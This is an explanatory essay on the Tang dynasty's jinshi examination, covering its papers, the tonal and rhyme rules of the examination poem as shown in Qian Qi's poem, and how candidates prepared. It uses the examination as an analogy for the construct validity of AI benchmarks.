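# The Tang poetry examination and AI benchmarks: when a test rewards form over ability

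## What was the Tang examination, and why did it test poetry?

The Tang dynasty, which ruled China from 618 to 907, chose some of its officials by written examination. From the late seventh century the most prestigious examination included a paper in literary composition, and by the middle of the eighth century candidates had to write a poem in strict metre for it. Critics in the Tang and since have complained that candidates learned the form of the poem and neglected what an official needs to know. People who test artificial intelligence (AI) now similarly worry that a high score may no longer show ability once everyone knows what earns it.

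In AI research, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI systems. The ability that a test's makers want to measure is called the construct, and construct validity is how far the score reflects that ability. A spelling test on words that pupils took home the night before has poor construct validity as a measure of how well they spell, but better validity as a measure of whether they did their homework. Judging how well the Tang examination worked therefore requires some idea of what the court wanted it to measure, and historians disagree about that.

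### The degrees and the candidates

A main source for the rules is the *Tongdian*, an encyclopaedia of institutions that the official Du You completed in 801. Chinese Text Project's *Imperial Examinations 3* gives the Chinese text of its chapter on Tang recruitment. Du You lists six regular degrees, three of them for specialists in law, calligraphy and mathematics. The xiucai ("flourishing talent"), the highest of the general degrees, was the first to die out, after the court began in the reign of Emperor Taizong (626–649) to punish prefects whose nominees did not pass. A later attempt to revive it failed.

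That left two degrees that ambitious families cared about. The mingjing, or "classics" examination, was larger and easier, and mainly tested memorisation of canonical texts. The jinshi, or "presented scholar" examination, was smaller, harder and far more admired, and the men who passed it were also called jinshi.

Candidates reached the capital by two routes. Some were students of the state schools, which tested them every winter and sent up those who did well. The rest studied elsewhere and needed a nomination from their prefecture. The official quota was three men a year for a large prefecture, two for a middling one and one for a small one, but Du You adds that in practice there was no fixed number. Local officials gave the nominees a ceremonial banquet, with an ode from the ancient *Book of Songs*, and the men then travelled to the capital with the officials who carried the annual accounts.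 By law, an official who nominated a man whose conduct did not match the recommendation faced a year of penal servitude, rising to three years if there were several such men. An official who held back a deserving man faced the same penalty.

In the capital, the Ministry of Revenue checked the candidates' documents, and the candidates paid their respects at the shrine of Confucius. On the day of the examination, soldiers guarded the site behind a fence of thorns, searched the candidates' clothes and questioned everyone who went in or out.

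### The papers

Until 736, a fairly junior official in the Ministry of Personnel, the vice-director of its Bureau of Merit Evaluations, ran the examinations. Du You writes that in that year the vice-director, Li Ang, criticized a jinshi candidate's writing, the candidate attacked him in return, and the court decided that the job needed a higher-ranking official. It gave the examinations to a vice-minister of the Ministry of Rites, and they remained with that ministry.

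By the early 750s the two main examinations had taken the following shape.

| | Mingjing | Jinshi |
|---|---|---|
| Opening paper | Masked text: one major classic, the *Classic of Filial Piety*, the *Analects* and the *Erya*, an ancient glossary | Masked text: one major classic and the *Erya* |
| Middle paper | Oral questions on the meaning of the classics, ten to a classic, with six right answers needed | One composition, by then normally a poem, and one rhapsody |
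| Final paper | Three policy questions | Five policy questions |

The masked-text paper tested memory. The examiner covered some characters in a line of a classic, and the candidate supplied them. Under a rule of 737, jinshi candidates needed only four right answers out of ten. The rhapsody (fu) was a long rhymed composition on a set topic. 董 (2015) counts 139 surviving examination rhapsodies in *試論唐代八韻試賦的用韻*, a study of their rhymes. For many of them, the examiners had prescribed the rhymes as well as the topic. The poem was much shorter, normally sixty characters, and also on a set topic. In the policy essay, the candidate answered a question on government, history or current affairs. Of the three jinshi papers, it was the closest in subject to an official's work.

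In the mid-eighth century at least, a jinshi candidate had to pass the masked text before he could sit the compositions, and the compositions before he could sit the policy essays. A man who failed in verse therefore never reached the questions about government. Under the rules, the compositions had no other effect on his result. Du You explains that a pass came in two classes, and that the class depended on how many masked passages and policy questions a man got right. In practice the class mattered little, because examiners had awarded only the lower one since the founding of the dynasty.

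The court kept some check on the examiners. From 737, the Ministry of Rites had to send the successful candidates' compositions and policy essays for a second reading by the Secretariat and the Chancellery, the two central offices that drafted and reviewed state business.

### How many passed

Du You gives round figures of about a thousand jinshi candidates, of whom one or two in every hundred passed, and about twice as many mingjing candidates, of whom one or two in every ten passed. Taken literally, these figures imply ten to twenty new jinshi a year and two to four hundred mingjing. The partly machine-made English version beside the Chinese on the Chinese Text Project gives the jinshi rate as "one or two out of a thousand", which the Chinese does not support.

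The number of men who passed varied. Yun (2024), in *The historical developments of civil service examination poems in China and Korea*, quotes a poem that the ninth-century writer Du Mu wrote after passing, in which he counts thirty-three successful men. The odds were still very long. An examiner who has to turn away ninety-eight of every hundred candidates, most of them well read, needs a test that shows clear differences among well-read men.

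The few candidates who passed became famous. Shen Jiji, a Ministry of Rites official in the later eighth century whom Du You quotes, wrote that the whole empire knew the new graduates' names in less than twelve days.

### A pass was not a post

Despite its fame, the jinshi degree only made a graduate eligible for office. The Ministry of Personnel then decided, by a separate procedure, whether he got a post and which one. In earlier dynasties, recruiting scholars and appointing officials had been one process. 赵 (2019), in *唐五代举、选分途视角中的开元礼科*, a study of a later degree in ritual, describes how the two began to separate under the Sui, the short dynasty before the Tang, and formally split in the Tang. After 736, different ministries handled them.

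Every year, from early winter to late spring, the Ministry of Personnel selected men for posts of the sixth rank and below. The court appointed more senior men without a test. The ministry assessed candidates on physical bearing, speech, calligraphy and written judgments. Candidates wrote first, and officials then interviewed them to assess their bearing and speech. Among acceptable men, the ministry was to prefer virtue, then talent, then length of service. It then asked each man what posting would suit him and proposed one. If he objected to three proposals, he had to wait until the following winter.

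The written judgment was a ruling on a legal or administrative case, and it resembled an official's daily work more closely than anything in the jinshi. *论唐代官试判的宗经特征* (陈, 2020) quotes the prefect Zhao Kuang, who called judgments what an official's work truly required and thought they were enough to reveal a man's ability. Du You describes how the test changed as applicants grew more numerous. At first the ministry took doubtful cases from real prefectural and county files and watched how applicants decided them. Those cases came to seem too easy, so examiners invented disputes between a "Mr A" and a "Mr B" that turned on old passages in the classics. When too many men could answer these as well, examiners turned to obscure books and hidden meanings, and Du You remarks drily that their only fear was that somebody might know the answer. The test involved no poetry, but it still lost touch with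 practice because the ministry had more applicants than it could place and needed reasons to reject them.

The shortage of posts developed gradually. The Tang author Feng Yan wrote that in Taizong's reign few educated men wanted office (translated into Japanese with a commentary in 髙瀬 and 江川, 2018, *『封氏聞見記』訳注（五）*). Prefectures gave them clothes and food for the journey to the capital, but some still begged to be excused. The ministry waited until it had a hundred or two hundred applicants, tested their calligraphy and judgments, and turned nobody away. For the later period, Du You gave figures of some 18,000 posts in the capital and the provinces, more than 120,000 people in the categories that could lead to one, and eight or nine men competing for each place. In the first half of the eighth century, some had waited over twenty years without a salary. A chief minister, Pei Guangting, responded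 with a system of promotion by seniority, which Du You thought had ruined the selection of talent.

Examination graduates were a small part of this crowd. Most of the people on Du You's list were students in local schools, palace guards, clerks and the like, and he adds that he could not count all those who entered through a relative's rank. According to *The Ba Gu Wen*, a book chapter on the essay form of later examinations, only 6 to 16 per cent of Tang officials entered through the examinations, and the great majority came from families already in office. Any effect the poem had on the quality of government therefore came through a minority of officials, though a conspicuous one.

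### When the poem came in

Under the first Tang emperors, jinshi candidates wrote only policy essays. In 634 the court added the reading of one classic or history. Style already counted, although the examination had no separate paper for literature. Chinese Text Project's *Imperial Examinations 5*, another chapter of the *Tongdian*, records that Wang Shiming, the examiner in 648, judged two candidates' character by their prose style and gave them bottom marks, though the whole capital admired their writing. When Emperor Taizong asked why, Wang replied that the men had a real gift for words, but that their writing was frivolous and showy, that they would never make sound officials, and that younger men would imitate them if he let them through. Taizong approved of the answer.

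That paper came a generation later. In 680 Liu Sili, then vice-director of the Bureau of Merit Evaluations, proposed the masked-text test for both the mingjing and the jinshi. In 681 an edict required mingjing candidates to get six of ten masked passages right and jinshi candidates to write two compositions. Only those who "knew the rules of writing", in the phrase Du You preserves, could go on to the policy essays.

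The ruling mentions two pieces of writing but doesn't specify a genre, and officials came to call the paper "miscellaneous writings". This vagueness is one reason scholars cannot agree on the date of the first examination poem. Yun summarizes the rival views. Zhao Yi, a scholar of the Qing dynasty (1644–1911), took the edict of 681 as the beginning. Xu Song, another Qing scholar, dated the first poems to the Kaiyuan reign period, 713 to 741. In a 2006 study, Zheng chose 679, but included poems from examinations other than the jinshi. Part of the dispute is therefore about what counts as an examination poem, and Zheng's date is compatible with either of the others.

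Scholars agree more on when the poem became standard. Yun cites the Tang specialist Fu Xuancong, who found that the miscellaneous writings came to mean only a poem and a rhapsody around 742, when the Kaiyuan period gave way to the Tianbao. Du (2001), in *The Formation and Development of the Three-Subject Imperial Jinshi Examination System*, gives a compatible outline: policy essays alone at first, three papers by the last years of Emperor Gaozong (who died in 683), an emphasis on the poem in the middle of the dynasty, and a turn back towards classics and histories near its end. The poem therefore became a fixed part of the literary paper about sixty years after that paper was introduced in 681, so the two changes may have different explanations.

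### Why test literature?

The explanation closest in time to the change is that the court introduced composition to discourage rote learning. Du You copies only the ruling of 681, but historians report that the edict also complained of jinshi candidates who recited old policy essays instead of studying. If so, the court wanted a task that candidates could not complete with a memorized answer, and a composition on an unseen topic was a sensible choice. The other change of those years, a masked-text paper, made candidates return to the wording of the classics, so in both examinations the court seems to have been trying to find out whether candidates had done the reading. On this view, officials introduced the literary paper to improve construct validity, having noticed that they no longer learned much from the existing test. This does not explain why the composition later had to be a poem.

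Shen Jiji gave a less flattering account. He wrote that Gaozong was often ill, and that his consort, the future Empress Wu (who reigned in her own name from 690 to 705), took a growing part in government. She had read widely in literature and history and was fond of "insect carving", a dismissive phrase for verbal ornament, and the state began to select men by their writing at this time. After she had ruled for more than twenty years, every high official had risen by literary skill and the practice was established. By the middle of the eighth century, even small boys were ashamed if they could not talk about writing.

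Shen wrote about a century after the edict, and a ruler's personal taste is easy to blame. Fashionable writing could also make a candidate's name in the capital when Taizong was still on the throne, as the story of Wang Shiming shows. But the second half of Shen's account is more credible than the first. The empress had been dead for over thirty years when the poem became standard, so her preferences cannot have decided the matter directly. The decision could have come from a generation of senior officials who owed their careers to composition and naturally thought it a good way to choose their successors.

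Modern historians have looked for a political motive. In the explanation associated with the twentieth-century historian Chen Yinke, Empress Wu used the jinshi to weaken the Guanlong bloc, the north-western aristocracy that had founded the dynasty and dominated its court. In Yun's version, the Guanlong families revered the Confucian classics, so an examination that gave more weight to literature took away their advantage. A Lumen Learning course text also describes recruiting officials from humbler families as central to her hold on power.

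Empress Wu did take an interest in the examinations. In 690 she had the candidates questioned at a palace hall in Luoyang over several days, and in 693 she replaced the Daoist classic *Laozi* on the syllabus with her own work on the duties of ministers. But an examination that supplied at most about a sixth of officials was a poor way to replace a ruling class, and Du You writes that the established families themselves came to aim for the mingjing and the jinshi. Learning to compose verse also takes years of books and tuition, which such families could best afford. Historians have disputed Chen's thesis ever since. Empress Wu may well have hoped for the result he describes, but the evidence that poetry produced it is poor.

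A more practical argument for testing poetry is that officials' work was largely writing. Tang edicts, memorials and formal letters used parallel prose, in which phrases are matched in pairs, much like the lines of a couplet in regulated verse. Someone who could compose a correct poem and a rhapsody within a time limit had shown much of the skill needed to draft state documents. Even the Ministry of Personnel looked for good style as well as good reasoning when it marked judgments. The argument is persuasive for the men who drafted edicts at court, but much less so for county officials, who had to collect taxes and settle disputes.

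Other historians think the court wanted something broader than skill in drafting. Yun, following a 2002 study by Zhang, suggests that a poem showed examiners a candidate's general culture and temperament, and that Confucian scholars believed poetry could improve morals, which made it a suitable accomplishment for officials. The historian David McMullen, quoted in *The Ba Gu Wen*, says that skill in composition in this period required command of a large memorised body of canonical, historical and literary texts, ease and even speed in writing, taste, and some ability to innovate within accepted limits. If that is right, a sixty-character poem could draw on most of a man's education and would have been a fair test of it, though it could not show whether well-educated men made good officials.

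Zhang's last reason is that regulated verse made the results easier to trust. It has fixed rules of length, rhyme, tone and parallelism, so an examiner could point to a fault and a second reader could confirm it. This mattered when a thousand candidates competed for perhaps fifteen places. Zhang's reason is a modern inference, and it fits the settled poem of the 740s better than the unspecified compositions of 681. But it agrees with the one standard Du You records from the edict, that a candidate went forward if he knew the rules of writing.

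## What rules did an examination poem have to follow?

The sixty characters of an examination poem normally fell into twelve lines of five. In the literary Chinese of the time, one character stood for one syllable and usually for one word. The form was a longer version of regulated verse, whose standard poems have four or eight lines of five or seven syllables each. Yun sets out the other requirements: every second line had to end on the same rhyme, in the level tone, for six rhymes in all; the tones had to follow a fixed pattern; and in most couplets the words of one line had to match those of the other. Candidates did not always follow these rules. The Qing dynasty, which revived the poem in the eighteenth century, made them stricter.

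### Level and oblique tones

Chinese is a tonal language, in which the pitch of a syllable helps determine its meaning. Medieval Chinese had four tones, called level, rising, departing and entering (Wu, 2022, *Tonal Prosody in Recent-style Verse of the Early Tang*). For regulated verse, poets grouped these into two classes, with the level tone in one and the other three in the other, called oblique. Anyone can write out and check the pattern of a line by marking each level syllable L and each oblique syllable O.

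A speaker of modern Mandarin can't do this reliably by ear. The entering tone, which belonged to syllables ending in p, t or k, has disappeared from Mandarin, and some of its words have moved into tones that descend from the old level one. *Shi*, "stone", for example, sounds level now but was oblique in the Tang. The safe method is to look each word up in a rhyme dictionary, which sorts characters by tone and rhyme.

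The main rule within a line is that the second and fourth syllables must belong to opposite classes. A line should contain a pair of level syllables, a pair of oblique ones, and a fifth syllable that gives one class the majority. This produces four basic line patterns.

| Odd lines, ending oblique | Even lines, ending level |
|---|---|
| O O L L O | L L O O L |
| L L L O O | O O O L L |

### From the line to the poem

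Each row of the table is also a couplet, because the two lines of a couplet must have opposite tones. A further rule, usually called linkage, requires the opening of each new couplet to match the tone of the opening of the line before it, so line 3 matches line 2, line 5 matches line 4, and so on. The tone of a line's first syllable can vary somewhat, so in practice the second syllable shows whether the poet has kept the rule.

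Together these rules leave the poet very little choice. Suppose a poem begins O O L L O. Line 2 must be the opposite, L L O O L. Line 3 needs a level second syllable, to agree with line 2, and an oblique ending, because it is an odd line. Only L L L O O has both. Line 4 is the opposite of that, O O O L L. Line 5 then needs an oblique second syllable and an oblique ending, which brings back O O L L O. The sequence repeats every four lines, so a candidate who had chosen the pattern of his first line had in effect chosen the pattern of all sixty syllables. (He could also let the first line rhyme, in which case it ended in a level tone and the first couplet was not a perfect opposite.)

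Few real poems match the basic patterns exactly. Wu cites a count by Duanmu and Stiennon of the seven-syllable regulated poems in *Three Hundred Tang Poems*, a famous later anthology, in which 32 per cent of the lines but only 1 per cent of the poems matched. Wu takes these figures as a reason to doubt that the patterns explain much about the verse. The rules allow most departures from the patterns. According to a traditional saying, the first, third and fifth syllables of a seven-syllable line don't matter, while the second, fourth and sixth must be distinct. In a five-syllable line, the free positions are the first and third, so somebody checking a poem has reason to test the second and fourth syllables rather than compare whole lines with a pattern.

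The saying allows too much freedom, as the linguist Wang Li showed in a 1958 study that Wu summarizes. If the first syllable of L L O O L becomes oblique, the line has only one level syllable left apart from the rhyme, a fault critics call the "lone level". A poet who wanted an oblique word there had to "save" the line by making the third syllable level, giving O L L O L. Poets also avoided making the third syllable of O O O L L level, because three level tones at the end of a line belonged to the freer old style of verse. On the other hand, Wang lists L L O L O as a variant of L L L O O, although its second and fourth syllables are both level. An examiner therefore had to know the recognised exceptions as well as the rules.

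### Rhyme and parallel couplets

The rhymes fell at the end of lines 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12. Words rhymed if the rhyme dictionary put them in the same category, whether or not they sounded alike in a candidate's own dialect. According to a 2012 study by He, quoted by Yun, examiners themselves found the rhymes so difficult that they proposed letting candidates bring rhyme dictionaries into the examination.

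In an eight-line regulated poem, the two middle couplets must be parallel. In the longer examination form, all six couplets except the first and last had to be parallel. Each word in the second line of a parallel couplet has the same grammatical role as the word in the same position in the first line, and usually a related meaning, but the tones must be opposite. A candidate working under a time limit might have to discard a good noun for the fourth position because it had a level tone.

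### How the rules developed

The oldest Chinese poems had no rules of tone. Those in the *Book of Songs* mostly have four-syllable lines and depend on rhyme and repeated phrases for their rhythm. Poets began to arrange words by tone in the Yongming reign (483–493) of the Southern Qi dynasty, when a group of writers that included Shen Yue, Xie Tiao and Wang Rong identified the four tones and built a new style on them. The idea was still unfamiliar under the next dynasty, the Liang, whose founding emperor asked a courtier, Zhou She, what the four tones were. Zhou replied "heaven's son is sage and wise", which in Chinese is four words, one in each tone. According to the dynasty's official history, the emperor still did not adopt the four tones.

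The early rules, as later writers recorded them, were mostly prohibitions. A list known as the "eight defects" includes four that concern tone. A poem has a "wasp's waist" if the second and fifth syllables of a line share a tone, and a "crane's knee" if the last syllables of lines 1 and 3 do. "Level head" and "rising tail" are similar clashes between the two lines of a couplet, the first at the beginning of the lines and the second at the end. Many scholars have credited Shen Yue with the list, but Wu doubts this because an earlier scholar, Takaki, found the crane's knee in 21 per cent of Shen's own poems. Poets of Shen's generation were also still trying out different arrangements. Yun finds quite different tonal schemes in two poems that Shen wrote within about two years of each other.

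By the early Tang, poets had grouped the four tones into two classes and replaced the separate prohibitions with a pattern for the whole poem. Wu says it is unclear why they grouped the tones this way. Yun emphasizes that the grouping left candidates with less to memorise.

Scholars agree that the code was complete by the last years of the early Tang, but Jia (1996), in *The "Pearl Scholars" and the Final Establishment of Regulated Verse*, notes that they still dispute who finished it and exactly when. Jia looks for the answer in an anthology by forty-seven scholars, all poets, whom Empress Wu gathered in 700 to compile an encyclopaedia. They included Shen Quanqi and Song Zhiwen, whom tradition credits with the final form. The anthology came out in 701. If the code settled at about this time, the composition paper of 681 predated the finished rules, and examiners of the 740s had inherited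 rules roughly forty years old.

### Qian Qi's poem

One of the best-known examination poems is by Qian Qi, whom critics counted among the "ten talents" of the later eighth century. *銭起論*, a Japanese essay on his work, reports that the Tang histories record him as passing the jinshi in 751. If he wrote the poem for that examination, it dates from that year.

The topic was "The spirit of the Xiang River plays the zither", a phrase from the *Songs of Chu*, an ancient anthology from the south. In legend, two daughters of the emperor Yao married his successor, Shun. When Shun died at Cangwu, they drowned themselves in the Xiang and became its goddesses. Qian Qi's twelve lines follow, with the tones Yun gives and a plain translation.

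| Line | Words | Tones | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | shan gu yun he se | O O L L O | She plays the Yunhe zither well, |
| 2 | chang wen di zi ling | L L O O L | the emperor's daughter, a spirit often heard of. |
| 3 | feng yi kong zi wu | L L L O O | The river god Feng Yi dances vainly by himself; |
| 4 | chu ke bu kan ting | O O O L L | the traveller in Chu cannot bear to listen. |
| 5 | ku diao qi jin shi | O O L L O | The bitter tune saddens metal and stone; |
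| 6 | qing yin ru yao ming | L L O O L | the clear notes enter the dark distance. |
| 7 | cang wu lai yuan mu | L L L O O | From Cangwu come grief and longing; |
| 8 | bai zhi dong fang xin | O O O L L | white angelica stirs with fragrance. |
| 9 | liu shui chuan xiao pu | L O L L O | Flowing water carries it along the Xiao's shore; |
| 10 | bei feng guo dong ting | L L O O L | mournful wind crosses Lake Dongting. |
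| 11 | qu zhong ren bu jian | O L L O O | The tune ends, and no one is to be seen; |
| 12 | jiang shang shu feng qing | L O O L L | above the river, a few peaks are green. |

The length is correct. The rhyme words are *ling*, *ting*, *ming*, *xin*, *ting* (a different character from the first) and *qing*, all level and all from one category of the rhyme dictionary. *Xin* no longer quite rhymes with the others in the usual Mandarin reading, which is another reason not to judge the rhymes by modern pronunciation. The second and fourth syllables contrast in tone in every line. Where one couplet meets the next, the second syllables of the adjoining lines match. They are level in lines 2 and 3, oblique in lines 4 and 5, and continue to alternate through lines 10 and 11.

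The poem begins O O L L O, so its lines should follow the sequence worked out above. Nine match it exactly, and lines 9, 11 and 12 differ only in the first syllable, where the poet had some freedom. Line 11 begins with an oblique syllable instead of a level one, and line 12 has the reverse change, so the tones of the last couplet are still exact opposites. Line 9 begins with the same tone as line 10. Qian Qi had a good reason not to change line 10 to restore the contrast, because an oblique first syllable there would have produced a lone level.

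Yun notes another difficulty in line 9, which some editions end with *xiang*, the name of the river, instead of *pu*, "shore". *Xiang* has a level tone, so it would put three level tones at the end of the line and remove the contrast with the end of line 10. Yun chooses *pu* because the rule calls for an oblique tone there. That is reasonable for a poem otherwise so regular, but if editors often settled doubtful readings this way, surviving examination poems may look more correct than the ones candidates handed in.

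Lines 9 and 10 are also the clearest parallel couplet in the poem.

| Position | Line 9 | Line 10 | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *liu*, flowing (L) | *bei*, mournful (L) | two modifiers |
| 2 | *shui*, water (O) | *feng*, wind (L) | two natural forces |
| 3 | *chuan*, carries along (L) | *guo*, crosses (O) | two verbs of movement |
| 4–5 | *xiao pu*, the Xiao's shore (L O) | *dong ting*, Lake Dongting (O L) | two places on the water |

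Lines 7 and 8 are cleverer. Cangwu is the place where Shun died, but the two characters of its name literally mean "dark green" and "parasol tree", so they match the colour and the herb in "white angelica". A strict reader might still object that a place is paired with a plant, while a more sympathetic one would enjoy the pun.

Admirers have long singled out the last two lines. For ten lines the poem describes music through its effect on gods, travellers, stone, water and wind. Then the music stops, and only a silent view of the hills remains. Nobody is visible, which suits a player who was a spirit, and the poem names no feeling where a weaker poet would have explained the sadness. The ending also completes the set topic without repeating it, while meeting the last of six compulsory rhymes.

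Yun cites a 2018 study by Chen that ranks the poem as the best of all Tang examination poems, written as if a god had helped. The *Old Tang History*, an official history of the tenth century, also suggests supernatural help. It says Qian Qi was staying at an inn on a moonlit night when he heard somebody in the courtyard recite these two lines. He went out, found nobody, and wrote them down. When the examination called for the rhyme word *qing*, he used them as his ending, and the examiner praised them as unsurpassable. The story is a legend, but in it Qian Qi comes to the examination with the ten best words of his poem already prepared.

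### What an examiner could check

An examiner could count the lines and syllables at a glance. With a rhyme dictionary and a list of the permitted exceptions, he could check the rhymes and tones of Qian Qi's poem without judging its quality as poetry. Checking parallelism was nearly as mechanical, since two readers would agree that "water" and "wind" are both nouns in the same position and would disagree only over pairings like Cangwu and the angelica.

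Examiners had to judge how well a candidate treated the topic. He had to keep to the spirit and her zither for sixty syllables and still find something to say about them. Assessing an allusion took both knowledge and judgement. In the *Songs of Chu*, the phrase about the zither comes just before one in which Feng Yi dances, so line 3 shows that Qian Qi recognised the source. A learned examiner could confirm this, but he had to rely on his own taste to decide whether the allusion improved the poem.

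The overall quality of the writing was even harder for an examiner to assess by counting. If Qian Qi had ended his poem by saying that the music was beautiful and the listener wept, in words with the same tones and rhyme, the couplet would have passed the same mechanical tests. The rules gave an examiner firm grounds for rejecting a faulty poem, but he had to use his own judgment to choose between two correct ones.

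## How did candidates prepare for the papers?

Examiners needed no taste to mark the masked-text paper, since a candidate either supplied the missing characters or didn't. Candidates also found easier ways to prepare for it than for the other papers. For the essays and verse they had practice pieces, phrase books and manuals, and it is much harder to say whether a man using these was getting an education or only rehearsing.

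### The masked-text paper

Du You writes that the examiner took the classic a candidate had studied, covered the page on both sides so that only one column of text showed, and laid slips of paper over parts of that column. A slip normally hid three characters, but the number varied, and so did the pass mark.

As the number of candidates grew, examiners made the paper harder, and Du You says bluntly that they did so to fail people. They chose isolated passages and detached phrases, or wording so similar to other passages that a candidate could not tell which one he was looking at. In the worst cases, they covered the column right up to the commentary and left one or two characters showing at the bottom. This trick was called *daoba*, roughly "pulling it out upside down".

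Candidates responded by stringing the isolated and obscure lines together into poems and rhapsodies, which they learned by heart. A dozen or so pieces were enough to cover all the hard cases. But Du You says that on ordinary passages and the main ideas of the book, many candidates stood "facing a wall", an old expression for a man who has not studied.

Du You doesn't explain why so few verses were enough, but the canon was fixed, and examiners who wanted only its oddest lines were choosing from a small part of it. As they chose stranger lines, candidates had fewer to learn. If examiners had picked passages at random, the questions would have been easier, but candidates would have had to read the whole book to be sure of answering them.

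This is the clearest case in the Tang record of preparation that improved a candidate's result but taught him little. However, the only evidence is one official's description, which gives no number more exact than "many".

In 737 the court set the pass mark for the mingjing at five slips in ten and also required questions on the general meaning of each classic. Du You does not connect this change with the memory verses, but a string of odd lines would not have helped candidates answer such questions. In 752 Yang Jun, the vice-minister of Rites, had examiners leave three columns open instead of one and forbade them to mask broken-off or ambiguous phrases. His rule restored some of the context that a real reader would use. It also restricted examiners, which suggests that he thought the questions were at fault as well as the candidates.

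Jinshi candidates had less need of the verses, because four right answers in ten were enough for them, and some may have needed fewer. Yun reproduces the scholar Peng's list of nine types of Tang examination poem, which includes the *shutie shi*, literally "poem to redeem the slips". The name suggests that a candidate who failed the masked text could sometimes make up for it by writing a poem.

### Choosing an easier book

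A candidate could also save himself work by choosing what to study. In 720 Li Yuancui, a vice-director of the Directorate of Education, which ran the state schools in the capitals, complained that mingjing candidates cared only about qualifying for office. They all studied the *Record of Rites* because it was short. Hardly anyone still studied four other classics: the *Rites of Zhou*, the *Ceremonies and Rites*, and the *Gongyang* and *Guliang* commentaries on an ancient chronicle. Li said that anyone who took up one of these had to study alone.

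To encourage students to study the neglected books, Li asked that schools assign a set amount of work, and that anyone who chose to be tested on one of these books go on to the policy essays with five masked passages right out of ten, instead of the six required by the rule of 681. The emperor agreed. The lower pass mark does not seem to have solved the problem, since in 789 the court was still trying to attract students to the ritual classics. It set up a separate examination in them, with thirty questions on the meaning of each book and special promotion for anyone who answered every question.

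Li's students had learned a real book, the *Record of Rites*, but they had read too narrowly. His complaint therefore differs from Du You's, although in both cases candidates had worked out the least they could read and still get a post.

Candidates could not always choose freely which texts to study or which degree to take. Empress Wu had removed the *Laozi* from the syllabus, but it returned in 706. It became more important in 733, when Emperor Xuanzong finished his commentary on it, and in 742 the *Erya* replaced it in the mingjing. The xiucai, which the court revived after 736, was in principle easier than the jinshi because it had neither a masked text nor a composition. But the examiners did not want the old degree back, and they turned the applicants away.

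### Practising policy essays

Candidates had long taken a shortcut with the policy essay by memorising other men's answers, which prompted the edict of 681. The best-known preparation from the later Tang took far more work. In 806 the poet Bai Juyi, who already had his jinshi degree, shut himself away to prepare for a decree examination. Emperors held these occasionally, separately from the regular degree examinations and each under its own title. According to Du You, they drew one or two thousand men, about one in a hundred passed, and the best of those received good posts at once.

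Bai prepared alongside his friend, the poet Yuan Zhen. According to the introduction to the *Celin* ("Forest of Policy Essays") on SimpleLits, a reading site for classical Chinese, he worked through the affairs of the day and wrote essays on seventy-five topics, including the causes of a state's rise and fall, the failings of the salt laws, frontier defence and the choice of generals, a ban on lavish burials, and Buddhism. He took second place and afterwards arranged the essays in four volumes as the *Celin*.

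Bai was certainly preparing for a test, but his seventy-five topics covered a large part of what the Tang government did, and he could hardly write against the salt laws without finding out how they worked. Even if this was cramming, it taught him the subject matter of his job. But once the essays were in circulation, another candidate could memorize Bai's answers and learn nothing else.

He also may not have been typical of jinshi candidates. Because the verse paper came before the questions on subjects such as the salt laws, a candidate who expected to fail in verse had little reason to spend months studying those laws and more reason to practise poems.

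### Learning to write the poem

A good deal of Tang teaching on verse survives because of the Japanese monk Kūkai, who was in China from 804 to 806. Du Xiaoqin's survey of research on Tang verse forms, *五言诗律化进程与唐诗体式研究的思考与探索* (2016), notes that Kūkai collected many manuals of technique there and compiled the *Bunkyō hifuron* from them after he went home. According to SimpleLits's introduction to the book, its six parts deal with tone, parallelism, poetic forms and faults, and Kūkai meant it for Japanese readers who could not travel to China. So he did not compile it for examination candidates, though the manuals he used would have suited them as well as anyone else.

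Teachers also reduced the rules to jingles. Cai (2019), in *唐詩格律發展的關鍵進程*, finds one in a Japanese manual, the *Sakumon daitai*, which carries on the methods of the early Tang writer Yuan Jing. It runs "two and four differ, two and nine match". The numbers count syllables through a whole couplet of ten, so the ninth is the fourth syllable of the second line. In Qian Qi's first couplet, syllable two is oblique, four is level, and nine is oblique again. The second and fourth syllables of the second line must also contrast, so its second syllable has to be level, the opposite of the one above it. The jingle's seven Chinese characters gave a student the tonal contrast within the line and between the two lines, but he still had to remember the rule linking one couplet to the next.

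Rhymes, which depended on the dictionary, took more memory. Takatsu's *科挙制度と中国文化* begins with rhyme, and treats the verse examinations, which lasted some five hundred years, as a test that set the standards of a whole culture. In practice, candidates used few of the available rhyme words. Yin Yin and Zhao Duo wrote on the same topic, a vision in which the deified Laozi congratulated the dynasty on its endless reign. Their poems each have eight rhymes instead of the usual six, and share five rhyme words: *xuan*, *qian*, *nian*, *chuan* and *ran*. This overlap is not necessarily the result of drilling, since Vedal, whom Yun quotes, found that poets relied on the same small stock of rhymes outside the examinations.

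Candidates could take ready-made wording from phrase books. Nagata (2008), in *『文場秀句』小考*, discusses one called the *Wenchang xiuju*, "Fine Phrases from the Literary Arena", which appears in a story about Feng Dao, a chief minister of the 920s or 930s. Feng came from a farming family, and a colleague joked that if he walked too fast he would drop his copy of the *Tuyuan ce*, a primer used in village schools. Feng's reply left the colleague deeply ashamed. Feng said that famous scholars had compiled the primer and that he could recite it, while the gentlemen at court read only the *Wenchang xiuju*, called that studying for the examinations, and stole their way into high office.

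Feng was returning an insult, some years after the Tang had ended. Nagata also points out that only one version of the story, in an official history of 974, mentions the phrase book, although a manuscript from Dunhuang in the north-west lists it together with the primer. The story is decent evidence that people knew of such books and looked down on them, but nobody knows how many Tang candidates depended on one.

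### The shape of an examination poem

The poems are better evidence of preparation. Xue Yajun, whom Yun cites, wrote a 2010 article on their *taoshi*, or "set patterns", and some are easy to see in the poems Yun reprints.

The opening couplet usually restates the topic. Lu Zhao had to write on "The wind does not sound the twigs", an image of good government, and began: "Softly a gentle wind arrives; it passes the twigs and they make no sound." The couplet uses nearly every word of the topic, and *ming*, "to sound", sets the rhyme for the rest of the poem. Many other candidates also took their rhyme from the topic, as Qian Qi did with *ling*, "spirit". A candidate who had learned this could write two of the twelve lines and settle his rhyme category using the topic alone.

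Four parallel couplets then developed the topic. The stock solutions for the last couplet were to praise the emperor or to turn the topic into a request for help.

| Topic | Candidate | Last couplet |
|---|---|---|
| Welcoming spring in the eastern suburb | Zhang Zhuo | The sacred dynasty gives many rewards; I hope it will raise up one who has sunk. |
| Welcoming spring in the eastern suburb | Wang Chuo | Who will pity the man in the shade, and let him stretch with the wintering insects? |
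| The winter sun is lovable | Chen Feng | If I may come near its last rays, I hope it will turn and shine without favour. |
| Blue comes from indigo | Lü Wen | Had nobody picked it in its season, its colour would almost have gone to waste. |

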